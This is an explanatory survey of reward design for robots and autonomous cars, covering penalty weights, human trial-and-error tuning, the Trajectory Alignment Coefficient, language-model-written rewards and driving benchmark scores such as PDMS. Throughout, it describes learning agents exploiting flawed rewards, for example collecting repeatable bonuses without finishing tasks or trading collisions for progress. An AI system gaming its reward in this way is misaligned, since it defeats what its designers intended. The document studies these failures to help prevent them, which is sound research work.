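A simulated motor can reverse direction at every step without overheating or wearing out its gears. If a simulated robot receives a reward only for speed, it may learn a violent, rattling gait that a real robot could not reproduce or would not survive for long. Designers therefore subtract penalties. A typical reward for a four-legged robot might be

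r = exp(−(v − v*)²/σ) − c₁ Σ τᵢ² − c₂ Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ′)² − c₃ n.

The first term is largest when the robot's speed v matches the commanded speed v*, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the two speeds diverge. The second penalises the torque τᵢ of each motor, which stands for energy use and heat. The third penalises the difference between each motor command aᵢ and the previous one aᵢ′. This difference is a rough substitute for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The last counts the contacts n between the ground and parts other than the feet, such as the knees. Many designers also add terms for slipping feet, bouncing and tilting.

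Some of these penalties represent things people care about. Producing torque uses electricity and wears out gears, so its penalty has a correct weight, at least in principle. A penalty for tilting is closer to the driving-style rewards that Knox criticised, and it can discourage a lean that would prevent a fall. Other penalties partly compensate for the simulator's inaccuracies. If a simulated motor follows every command instantly and the real one lags behind, discouraging sudden changes keeps the policy to movements that the two motors perform similarly. The right weight for that purpose depends on the quality of the simulator, not on anyone's preferences.

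Penalties that are too heavy can keep the robot from learning to walk. With σ = 0.25 and a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still earns exp(−4), or about 0.02 per step. A good walker with penalties of 0.3 earns 0.7. But a robot early in training whose speed is off by 0.8 metres per second earns only 0.08 before penalties and −0.22 after them. Standing still scores higher, so the robot may never learn to walk well. With penalties ten times smaller, the same robot would earn about 0.05, more than it would by standing still. Designers can start with small penalties and raise them later, as Knox and colleagues proposed for the crash penalty in driving.

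Rewards for purely simulated robots can contain the opposite incentive. OpenAI published a handwritten formula that makes the simulated one-legged Hopper do a backflip:

reward = spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × power + 0.05 × backward speed).

Here "spin" is the speed of backward rotation. "Power" is the sum of each motor command multiplied by the speed of its joint, which roughly measures how hard the motors work. So the formula rewards what a torque penalty is meant to reduce, and it has no term for a soft landing.

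OpenAI took two hours to write a reward formula for the simulated Hopper's backflip. It also trained a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour, and considered the result more elegant than the formula's. While the evaluator gave this feedback, the policy practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours. A simulator runs much faster than real time, but a physical Hopper would have to practise for the full 70 hours, and much of that time would go to failed landings.

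### Damage that the reward does not measure

A torque penalty can use readings from the robot's own motors. Damage to the surroundings is harder to penalize, because the designer has to anticipate it and install a sensor that detects it. An arm that knocks over a wine glass may register only a slight bump, and its force readings are the same whether it tips a glass of water onto a laptop or into the sink.

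*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds for studying such problems, including side effects and unsafe exploration. Each world has a reward that the learner receives and a performance function that it does not observe. The researchers call a problem one of specification if the two differ, and one of robustness if they are the same and the difficulty lies elsewhere. The performance function makes side effects easy to count, but an experimenter has to write it in advance. In a real kitchen, someone has to notice side effects such as broken glass.

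Penalising every contact with an object not named in the instruction would cover many accidents. But it would also penalise a robot arm for moving a cup out of the way before opening a drawer, even though the owner may want the cup moved. The penalty would be the same for brushing a curtain as for hitting a child unless the sensors could distinguish the two.

### How much has happened on real machines

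The grasping hand, the flipped brick, the circling bicycle and the sliding humanoid were all simulated. The radio circuit was real, but it was not a robot. Recent work adds little evidence from physical robots. RoboReward's premature top scores, which *Robometer* reported in 2026, come closest to a documented failure. The robot examples in *AI Finds A Way*, also from 2026, are mostly older episodes.

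The small number of cases doesn't show that hacking is rare on hardware. Designers train most policies in simulation first, where they can find and correct the worst reward errors before using a real machine. Engineers watching a real robot will also stop it when it starts behaving strangely, and they may never write about it. Collections of anecdotes can't show how common hacking is, because they don't count the training runs in which nothing went wrong.

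Physical robots have also had fewer chances to find flaws in the reward. The real robot that Tan and colleagues trained in 2025 needed about 150 attempts to learn its task, while Popov's simulated arm made roughly 67,000. If longer training on hardware becomes practical, errors in the reward that 150 attempts did not reveal may start to matter.

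## How are rewards tuned in practice, and can software do it better?

Most rewards for robots and cars are weighted sums like the one for the walking robot, with a term for each thing the designer wants or wants to avoid. The designer guesses the weights, trains a policy, watches what it does, changes a weight and trains again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert users of reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which Knox warns against in the seventh check.

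Tuning a reward by trial and error is slow because each guess requires a training run. A reward with eight terms and three candidate weights for each has 6,561 combinations, and the best weight for one term depends on the others. The designer also judges each reward by the policy that one learning algorithm produced from it, and may therefore choose a reward that suits the algorithm better than the task. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting the reward.

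### Thirty experts and four numbers

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. Giving 1 for every fed step and 0 for the rest matches the true score exactly.

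Booth and colleagues trained a Q-learning program on 5,196 choices of the four numbers and ranked the choices by the true score. They then changed the program's settings and ranked the choices again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. A similar comparison of four learning algorithms on 107 rewards gave values between −0.08 and 0.25. One of these rewards led to about 46 fed steps per episode with a variant of DQN and almost none with A2C, an actor-critic method.

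Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did for the drawer, so some of the disagreement in the first comparison reflects a changed task. The comparison of algorithms is easier to interpret because the best policy under each of the 107 rewards was the correct one, at least when food and water were close together.

The researchers then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Most were graduate students at American research universities who had used or studied reinforcement learning. The designers of the ten best agents earned a bonus. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. The best policy under the reward was correct for 83% of the submissions when the two were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners, so more than half of the participants had failed to express the task.

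Overfitting was also common. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was low, at 20,000 extra fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode, but some gaps were large. One participant discarded a reward that produced about 28 fed steps per episode with the DQN variant and submitted one that produced 0.2.

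In describing their thinking aloud, 83% of the participants said they rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, which often produced the wrong rewards. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant chose 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 per step. If it walks to the food without getting thirsty, it earns 9 × 0.3 on the way, about 10 × 1 while eating, and about −9 on the way back. The total is about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On 61% of trips, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food and earns even less. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay at the water and never eat.

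Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn without it. The study covers only one toy task, but that task has just four numbers to set, and a computer can calculate its best policy. Designers of driving rewards have more weights to set and can't calculate the best policy to check for mistakes.

### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

Some of these mistakes are detectable without training anything. A person ranks a few recorded attempts from best to worst, the reward function gives each attempt a return, and software compares the two orderings. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call the result the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

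TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both orderings rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only in the returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In one example, a car has four possible outcomes. One is a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving safely, worth 10, and a 10% chance of crashing, worth −50, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

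| Outcome | Return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% arrival, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The orderings agree on five pairs and disagree only on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The cause is a crash penalty that is too small. If a crash scores −90, the gamble returns 0 and ties with parking, which raises the TAC to 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. At −100, the gamble returns −1 and the TAC is 1. But a TAC of 1 only shows that the reward ranks the listed outcomes correctly. A car that crashes on one trip in 20 would still return 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and beat the parked car. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable would notice the problem only after adding such a car to the list. Muslimani and colleagues therefore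 advise ranking attempts that differ widely in behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, they found that scores based on 12 attempts closely tracked scores based on 1,200.

Potential-based shaping leaves the TAC unchanged if all the attempts start from the same situation.

In one study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the reward values and the ranked recordings, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. Showing them each reward's TAC raised this to 93%, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised it to 95%. Their workload ratings also fell, from 3.2 to about 1.9 on a seven-point scale. However, the ranking came from the task's true score, which real projects don't have. The study also didn't include the time an expert would need to make the ranking.

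Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners had to tune the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft should land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the returns that their current weights gave to both clips in a pair, but only six also saw the TAC.

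Policies trained on the final rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts for participants who saw the TAC and 20% for the five who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant. The spread among those five is consistent with one participant's reward working almost perfectly and the other four hardly working at all, so one more successful reward in that group would have narrowed the gap considerably. The TAC also saved little labour. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 without.

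### From a score to a training loss

Software could make those changes instead. The usual methods for training networks adjust each weight slightly in the direction that improves a score. The TAC gives them no direction, because it stays the same until a pair of attempts changes order. When there are no ties, it is the average of y × sign(G₁ − G₂), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two attempts in a pair, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. Muslimani and colleagues replaced the abrupt sign function with a smooth curve, the hyperbolic tangent, to get a loss they call Soft-TAC:

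loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

The larger α is, the closer the curve comes to the sign function and the closer the average comes to the TAC.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for learning rewards from preferences, has a large gradient when the reward model ranks a pair opposite to its label by a wide margin. If the predicted returns differ by 5 in the wrong direction and α is 1, the gradient with respect to that difference has magnitude 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.0002 under Soft-TAC. A careless label therefore has little influence under Soft-TAC, but so does a correct label that the model gets badly wrong early in training. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong labels don't change the best solution. The proof assumes that each label is more likely right than wrong, and that some reward the model can represent fits all the true preferences.

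The clearest gain came in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, where software had to learn the weight for progress along the track. The game's default reward sets this weight to 1.0, and the resulting agent lapped in 276.0 seconds. Cross-entropy set it to 0.5, which led to a lap time of 277.7 seconds, and Soft-TAC set it to 7.0, which led to 270.7 seconds. But the labels came from lap times, not from people's opinions. With human labels in Lunar Lander, agents landed successfully in 70% of attempts with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could be chance, compared with 100% with the default reward. For the one-legged Hopper, the two losses led to returns of 1,011 and 991, compared with 2,540 for training on the original reward.

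### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the whole reward function as code. The process resembles manual tuning. The model proposes a reward, an agent trains on it, the trained policy is scored, and the model revises the code.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the part of the simulator's code that defines its variables. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per round, and a fitness function supplied by the benchmark scored the policy trained on each. For the next round, GPT-4 received the best reward and a record of how each of its terms had changed during training. Five rounds and five restarts produced 400 candidates per task. The winners beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. However, *Eureka* used the same training algorithm for all the final rewards, and given Booth's results, the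 ranking may not hold with another.

A later paper, *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied how such rewards fail by having Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small mazes. In a maze with lava, Haiku's first attempt lowered the success rate to 38%, from 64% without shaping. The two most common faults were bonuses the agent could keep collecting without finishing the task and code that misinterpreted the simulator's variables. Haiku then revised its rewards using training results and a list of typical faults. In a maze where the agent must fetch a key to open a door, the revised rewards led to 97.6% success, compared with 2.3% without shaping.

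Much of this gain may have come from better instructions. When the model also had the list of faults and a full description of the variables for its first attempt, the benefit of revising became uncertain. Across two mazes and three models (Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), none of the six differences between the two approaches was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Using the same budget for a group of four candidates was also competitive. *MLREF* (2026) makes revisions more selective by having the model add, delete, modify or rewrite individual parts of the reward.

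*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to driving in the CARLA simulator. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, plans each stage of training and writes five reward functions, each paired with traffic conditions to practise in. It then scores video clips of the resulting drivers and picks the pair to build on. The table shows success rates for overtaking on a multi-lane road, from 100 tests at each traffic density.

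| Training method | Empty | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's reward | 99% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| Expert's reward, expert's traffic schedule | 100% | 92% | 83% | 77% |
| Model-written reward, five revisions | 100% | 85% | 76% | 70% |
| Peng and colleagues' system | 100% | 99% | 95% | 93% |

The system's 31-point lead over the expert's reward in dense traffic can't all be due to a better reward, because the traffic schedule changed too. A good schedule alone raised the result with the expert's reward from 62% to 77%. Without a schedule, a model-written reward reached 70% after five revisions, up from 48% for its first version.

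### A racing game with no formula for success

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) replaced the fitness function with a written goal, to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and a filter based on the TAC kept five for training. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of trained agents, using video and driving data. One of the researchers watched the winning agent and wrote comments for GPT-4o to use in the next round.

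The benchmark was GT Sophy, an agent that had beaten top human players after being trained with a reward refined by experts. A new agent counted as valid if its time touching other cars and its time off the track were each no higher than the highest value among five GT Sophy agents. The researchers ran each version of their system ten times.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
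|---|---|---|---|
| Valid final agents | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The version with one reward per round also received human comments, so the comments appear to have mattered more for clean driving than the larger search did. The search also took a lot of computing time. A full GT Sophy training run takes about ten days on one data-centre graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each run of the full system trained 20 agents for a fifth of that time, or about 40 days in total on the same equipment.

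GPT-4.1 agreed with human players 74% of the time, nearly as often as the players agreed with one another (79%). With video alone, its agreement with them dropped to 63%. The TAC filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict the better agent with reasonable accuracy and a run collected at most 40.

GPT-4o chose the reward terms better than it chose their weights. All 200 rewards it wrote for the full system covered progress, collisions and leaving the track. When the researchers retuned the weights to match the best reward, the correlation with it rose to nearly 1 on average. Retuning did not always repair a poor reward, however. When they retrained agents on two retuned rewards, one agent finished in better positions but collided more.

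### Who supplies the final score?

Whatever selects the winning reward in these loops ends up specifying the task. Eureka used the benchmark's fitness function. Such a function is easier to write than a reward because it only has to score finished policies, not help a learner improve. It still has to rank them correctly, and a search through 400 candidates favours any reward whose policies the function scores too highly.

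Peng and colleagues define fitness as the success rate, which counts a crash and a failure to arrive in time as equally bad. A car that crashes on 99 trips out of 100 and completes the other therefore scores higher than one that stays parked. In the TAC example, the success rate is 1 for the safe arrival, 0.9 for the gamble, and 0 for both the parked car and the crash. This orders four pairs as the person did, reverses one and ties one, so the TAC is 3/√(6 × 5), or 0.55, lower than the 0.67 for the reward with the weak crash penalty.

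GPT-4o also had the collision rates and its own scores for the video clips when it chose among rewards, so it could favour one that produced careful driving. But no rule set how much collisions should count in that choice. The final policy still collided in 7 of its 100 overtaking tests in dense traffic.

In the Gran Turismo study, the score was based on GPT-4.1's interpretation of "good sportsmanship", and a researcher corrected the result through comments. When a language model wrote the comments instead, seven of the ten final agents exceeded the limits on contact or time off the track. Ma and colleagues had taken those limits from GT Sophy, whose reward experts had tuned by hand, so even their test of the automated system depended on manual tuning.

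## What happens when a driving benchmark or human driving becomes the reward?

Some developers avoid writing a driving reward by training a car on a benchmark's score. Others reward the car for staying close to a human driver's path. Both rewards depend on other people's choices, since the benchmark's designers set the weights in the score and the human driver may have made mistakes.

### The NAVSIM score

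NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark that consists of short recordings of real city driving. A driving model receives the camera images from one moment and plans the car's path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the plan earns a predictive driver model score, or PDMS. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, give the formula as

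PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12.

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC (no collision) falls to 0 if the car causes a collision.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) falls to 0 if the car leaves the road.
- EP (ego progress) measures how far the car gets along its route, compared with a rule-based planner.
- TTC (time to collision) falls if the car comes too close to hitting something.
- C (comfort) falls if the car accelerates, brakes or turns too sharply.

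The extended version, EPDMS, adds two multipliers, one for driving in the right direction (DDC) and one for obeying traffic lights (TLC). It also adds lane keeping (LK) and splits comfort in two. HC takes the car's recent motion into account, and EC checks that successive plans are consistent:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC)/16.

EPDMS also has a "human filter". If the human driver scored zero on a term in a scene, the filter ignores the model's result on that term. This makes sense if the driver had to cross a line to get around a parked truck. But Lian and colleagues found a recording from Singapore in which the driver goes the wrong way down the opposite lane, and one from Las Vegas in which the driver turns left against the traffic light. A model that makes the same mistake in the same scene loses no points for it.

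### How many collisions is faster driving worth?

Suppose a cautious model always scores 0.8 on progress and 1 on every other metric. Its PDMS is (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12 = 11/12. A faster model with full progress scores 1 in each scene without a collision and 0 in each scene with one. If it causes a collision in one scene out of 12, it also averages 11/12, so the two models get the same score. Under EPDMS, they tie when the faster model causes a collision in one scene out of 16.

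This is only an illustration. It leaves out the near misses that such a fast model would probably have in other scenes, each of which could lower that scene's score by up to 5/12 through the TTC term. It also doesn't account for how bad the collisions are, because the formula doesn't distinguish a scrape from a fatal crash. However, PDMS does rank a parked car above one that is certain to crash, unlike seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues examined. A car that stands still without endangering anyone scores 7/12, and a crash scores 0.

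Published results show a smaller version of the same trade-off. The table compares the human drivers' scores from Lian and colleagues with those of a model from *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Both sets of scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 87.4 | 94.7 |
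| Model | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 100 | 92.9 | 95.1 |

The human drivers lose points almost entirely for making less progress. The model scores higher because it drives further, although it causes a collision in about one in 125 scenes. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since the recorded traffic reacted to the human driver and can't react to the model. Even so, a PDMS above the human average does not show that a model drives more safely than people.

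### Why training on the score can lower it

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses EPDMS as the reward for a vision-language model that had already learned to imitate human driving. The model is trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value estimates. GRPO samples several plans for the same scene. To calculate each plan's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the plan's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely.

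They tested the result on difficult real and synthetic scenes. They used the synthetic scenes to test whether the car can correct itself. The first three columns of results are for the real scenes.

| Training | NC | DAC | EP | EPDMS, real | EPDMS, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 | 65.1 | 44.4 |
| GRPO on EPDMS | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.4 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| GRPO on a weighted sum | 93.2 | 76.5 | 89.0 | 62.3 | 38.5 |
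| PPO with constraints | 98.6 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 53.6 |
| GRPO with constraints | 95.7 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

Training the car with the benchmark score EPDMS as its reward lowered its EPDMS on the test scenes. The car made more progress, but the share of real scenes in which it caused a collision rose from 4.7% to 10.3%. This is not reward hacking, because the proxy reward itself fell.

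Girgis and colleagues attribute the problem to the multiplication in the score. A plan that only leaves the road scores 0, the same as one that also runs a red light and hits a car. If every plan in a group breaks some rule, all the rewards are 0 and don't indicate which plan came closest to being acceptable.

Dividing by the standard deviation may add to the problem. In a group of two plans, if one crashes and the other is perfect, their rewards are 0 and 1, and their advantages are −1 and +1. If both are safe but one is slower, their rewards might be 11/12 and 1, but their advantages are still −1 and +1. Training then pushes as strongly towards a little more progress as towards avoiding a crash.

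But multiplication can't be the whole explanation, because Girgis and colleagues also tried four weighted sums, which still give partial credit after a violation, and all four resulting models performed worse than the imitation model. The table shows the best of the four, whose weights they chose based on the imitation model's weaknesses.

What worked was to turn the penalties into constraints. The learner maximises the average of the remaining terms, J, while keeping the share of plans that break each rule, cₖ, at or below 1%. It does this by maximising

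J − Σ λₖ(cₖ − 0.01),

where the sum runs over three rules: no at-fault collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. The multiplier λₖ rises as long as the learner breaks rule k too often and falls once it complies. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable rate of violations and leaves the weights to the algorithm.

The results also depended on whether the researchers standardised the reward and penalties before or after adding them up. Adding them first gave all the terms one denominator, so changing one multiplier also changed the influence of the others. The car's progress kept increasing even after the multiplier for leaving the road had nearly reached its maximum. Standardising each term separately raised EPDMS from 74.3 to 77.4 on the real scenes and from 43.6 to 51.6 on the synthetic ones.

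Most of the improvement over imitation came from staying on the road. With GRPO and constraints, the car still caused a collision in 4.3% of the real scenes, far above the 1% limit. PPO, an older algorithm that uses value estimates, unlike GRPO, reduced this to 1.4% with the same constraints, but its EPDMS was lower because it drove more slowly and left the road more often. Someone who cares most about collisions would choose PPO despite its lower score. Even the 1% limit is lenient, since it allows one collision per hundred four-second scenes, or about one every seven minutes of driving, though these scenes are harder than ordinary traffic.

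### A network that predicts the score

To calculate PDMS, the simulator needs the exact positions of road edges and vehicles, which most camera recordings lack. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to estimate the score from a front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation instruction and a proposed path. The model writes out its reasoning before giving its scores.

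Ordinary recordings contain few crashes, so the researchers added paths from other recordings and from driving models. Many of these paths would fail in the scene at hand. The researchers also added two scores that PDMS lacks. One measures whether the car follows its navigation instruction, since a car that should keep right at a fork can go straight on and still earn a high PDMS if it does so safely. The other covers red lights and solid lines. Its labels came from a larger vision-language model, so the reward model may also have learned that model's mistakes.

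On new scenes, the reward model judged collisions correctly in 80.6% of cases and road departures in 81.2%. Its progress estimates were off by 0.23 on average. For an otherwise perfect plan, an error that large changes PDMS by almost 10 points out of 100, slightly more than the gap between the cautious and fast models in the example above.

These errors matter when the reward model chooses between plans. Chen and colleagues had a driving model propose four plans per scene. Always picking the best one would have raised PDMS from 90.3 to 93.0, but the reward model's choices raised it only to 90.5. That gain came from picking faster and somewhat riskier plans, which raised the progress score from 84.4 to 87.1 but slightly lowered the scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision.

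It did better as a reward for training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a driving model and tested it over a whole route in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, so the car's actions affected the situations it faced later.

| Reward | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by the reward model | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
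| PDMS calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Calculated PDMS plus the two new scores | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

Although the reward model had not been trained on this simulator, it improved the driving score by about three quarters as much as the calculated PDMS did. But every version of the reward made the ride much rougher, and cars with higher overall scores were less comfortable. PDMS includes a comfort term, but Chen and colleagues note that nearly every path in their data gets full marks for it, so it rarely favours one plan over another. The term is also calculated for one four-second plan at a time, and a car that keeps switching between smooth plans can still jerk.

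### When the score and the driving disagree

Training on PDMS clearly improved closed-loop driving in the CARLA test. Rao and colleagues also report that a version of their model trained on more data beat the models they compared it with on NAVSIM, where it scored a PDMS of 95.6, and in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of a disagreement. It compares DrivoR, a driving model, with and without extra training data from SimScale, a collection that deliberately selects paths with a high EPDMS. The extra data raised the model's EPDMS from 48.3 to 54.7 but reduced the share of its routes it completed in HUGSIM from 49.8% to 46.4%. Its overall HUGSIM driving score still rose from 35.7 to 38.1, so even this evidence is mixed. It shows that a model with a higher benchmark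 score may not be better at reaching its destination.

High scores also depend on which scenes the test includes. The system in *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a PDMS of 94.1 on the standard NAVSIM test but an EPDMS of 47.0 on the difficult scenes. The two formulas differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder those scenes are. But a system that scores in the nineties on the standard test can still fail often on other scenes.

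### Staying close to a human driver

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a car with a reward for being where a human driver was at the same moment. Let δ be the distance between the car and the human's recorded position, κ the distance the human covered in the last time step, and v and v* the speeds of the car and the human. The reward per step is

r = α₃ exp(−α₁δ/(κ + ε)) + (1 − α₃) exp(−α₂|v − v*|).

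The three α values are constants, and the tiny ε prevents division by zero when the human stands still. Dividing by κ reduces the penalty for a given error at high speed. For example, with ten steps a second and α₁ = 1, a position error of half a metre gives a position reward of 0.61 if the human drives at 10 metres per second, but only 0.08 at 2 metres per second. Without this division, the car's score in the researchers' main test fell from 86.5 to 47.6.

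The reward depends on matching the human's timing as well as the route. If the human drives at 10 metres per second, a car that follows the same path one second later is 10 metres behind, and its position reward is practically zero, even if waiting that extra second was safer.

For this reason, the reward only makes sense while the traffic behaves as it did in the recording. If the car brakes earlier than the human did and a real driver behind it slows down, the human's recorded position is no longer a good place to be. Canevaro and colleagues therefore trained in a simulator where all other road users repeat their recorded movements. They also ended the episode with a penalty if the car hit something, left the road or strayed too far from the human's path. The penalties for hitting something and leaving the road are ordinary safety penalties, so the reward doesn't measure only human likeness.

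The method still worked well when the traffic did react. On nuPlan, a benchmark with recordings from four cities, it scored 86.5 with reactive traffic. The best earlier imitation method scored 83.3, and the same network scored 32.4 when it only copied the human's actions. Much of the gap between the two versions of the network arises because a network that only copies never learns to recover from its own small errors, while this car made such errors in training and earned more reward when it returned to the path. The remaining failures included late braking and overshooting turns.

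A car with this reward also learns from the human's mistakes. In the Singapore recording, it would get the highest reward by driving on the wrong side of the road. A rule-based score can correct some of these mistakes. Lian and colleagues used a trained network to adjust human paths with an EPDMS below 80. The score for obeying traffic lights rose from 70.4 to 77.5, but the score for consistency between successive plans fell from 56.6 to 49.3.

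### When no human has driven the path

Recordings of failed driving raise a different problem because they put the car in places where the human driver never was. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL …*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) trained a driving policy offline on recordings of imitation models driving with random noise added to their planned paths. Many of these drives ended in a crash, so keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, as offline methods often do, would have taught it to crash too.

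They built a "pseudo-expert" path to stand in for the missing human. For each position of the car, they took the two nearest points on the human's route and blended the paths the human followed from there. The reward subtracted a small amount for distance from this path and 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road or route. A separate training term, with weight α, also kept the policy close to the path.

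Without the separate term, the car crashed in 87.3% of tests with a sudden hazard, such as a vehicle cutting in. With α = 0.1, it crashed in 29.9%. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from overrated actions that the recordings did not contain. With α = 1, the crash rate rose to 48.8%, probably because the human never met the added hazard, so staying very close to the human's path can mean driving into it.

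A larger crash penalty did not reliably make the car safer. Raising it from 5 to 10 points lowered the crash rate in hazard tests from 46.2% to 28.1%, but at 20 points the rate was 37.2% and the car completed less of its routes. These tests used only 20 scenes, so part of the difference could be chance. Noguchi and Yamamoto also left jerk out of the reward, and the car's ride was rougher than with most models that only imitated humans.

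### Ranking the goals

In 2025, Abouelazm and colleagues turned their ranked goals back into weights because the learner needed a single number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) removed that step. Its learner keeps separate value estimates for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. It first discards actions that are clearly worse for safety, then compares the rest on risk, and so on down the list.

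A strict ranking can keep the car parked. Noisy value estimates make this more likely because two actions almost never tie exactly, so the learner rarely considers anything below the top of the ranking. The researchers therefore treat two actions as equal if their scores differ by less than a tolerance. To score an action, the learner predicts the distribution of its possible returns and measures how far it falls short of the best available return at each quantile.

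In CARLA tests at intersections without traffic lights, the method raised the success rate in the densest traffic from 43.4% with a weighted sum to 63.7%, and lowered the collision rate from 53.8% to 35.3%. But with twice the tolerance, the success rate was only 45.5%, about the same as with the weighted sum. The tolerance is also harder to interpret than a limit on the collision rate.

The order can also be wrong. Lane keeping ranks above progress here, so a car may hesitate to leave its lane to pass a parked truck. Knox and colleagues criticised this kind of preference for driving style over outcomes.

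### Cars that practise with copies of themselves

Rowe and colleagues used a handwritten reward, but in their simulator the same policy controls every car, so each car learns among others that react to it. Because this takes so much practice, they first spent 25 billion steps training a small network that receives exact positions instead of images. They then trained a larger network, DrivoR, to imitate the small one's plans using simulated images as input, and finally adapted it to real camera images.

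The reward has about a dozen parts. In the setting that the researchers call a careful driver, the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 for running a red light, and loses 3 for leaving the road. It loses 3 points for a collision, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, so a collision at 10 metres per second cancels out four successful trips of at most 20 seconds each. That is still a very lenient standard by the break-even method of Knox and colleagues.

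During training, each car gets its own random reward weights, which are also an input to the network. One network learns to drive both cautiously and aggressively, and the designer can choose between these styles later without retraining. This makes wrong weights easier to correct, but the designer still can't use them to account for an outcome that the reward leaves out.

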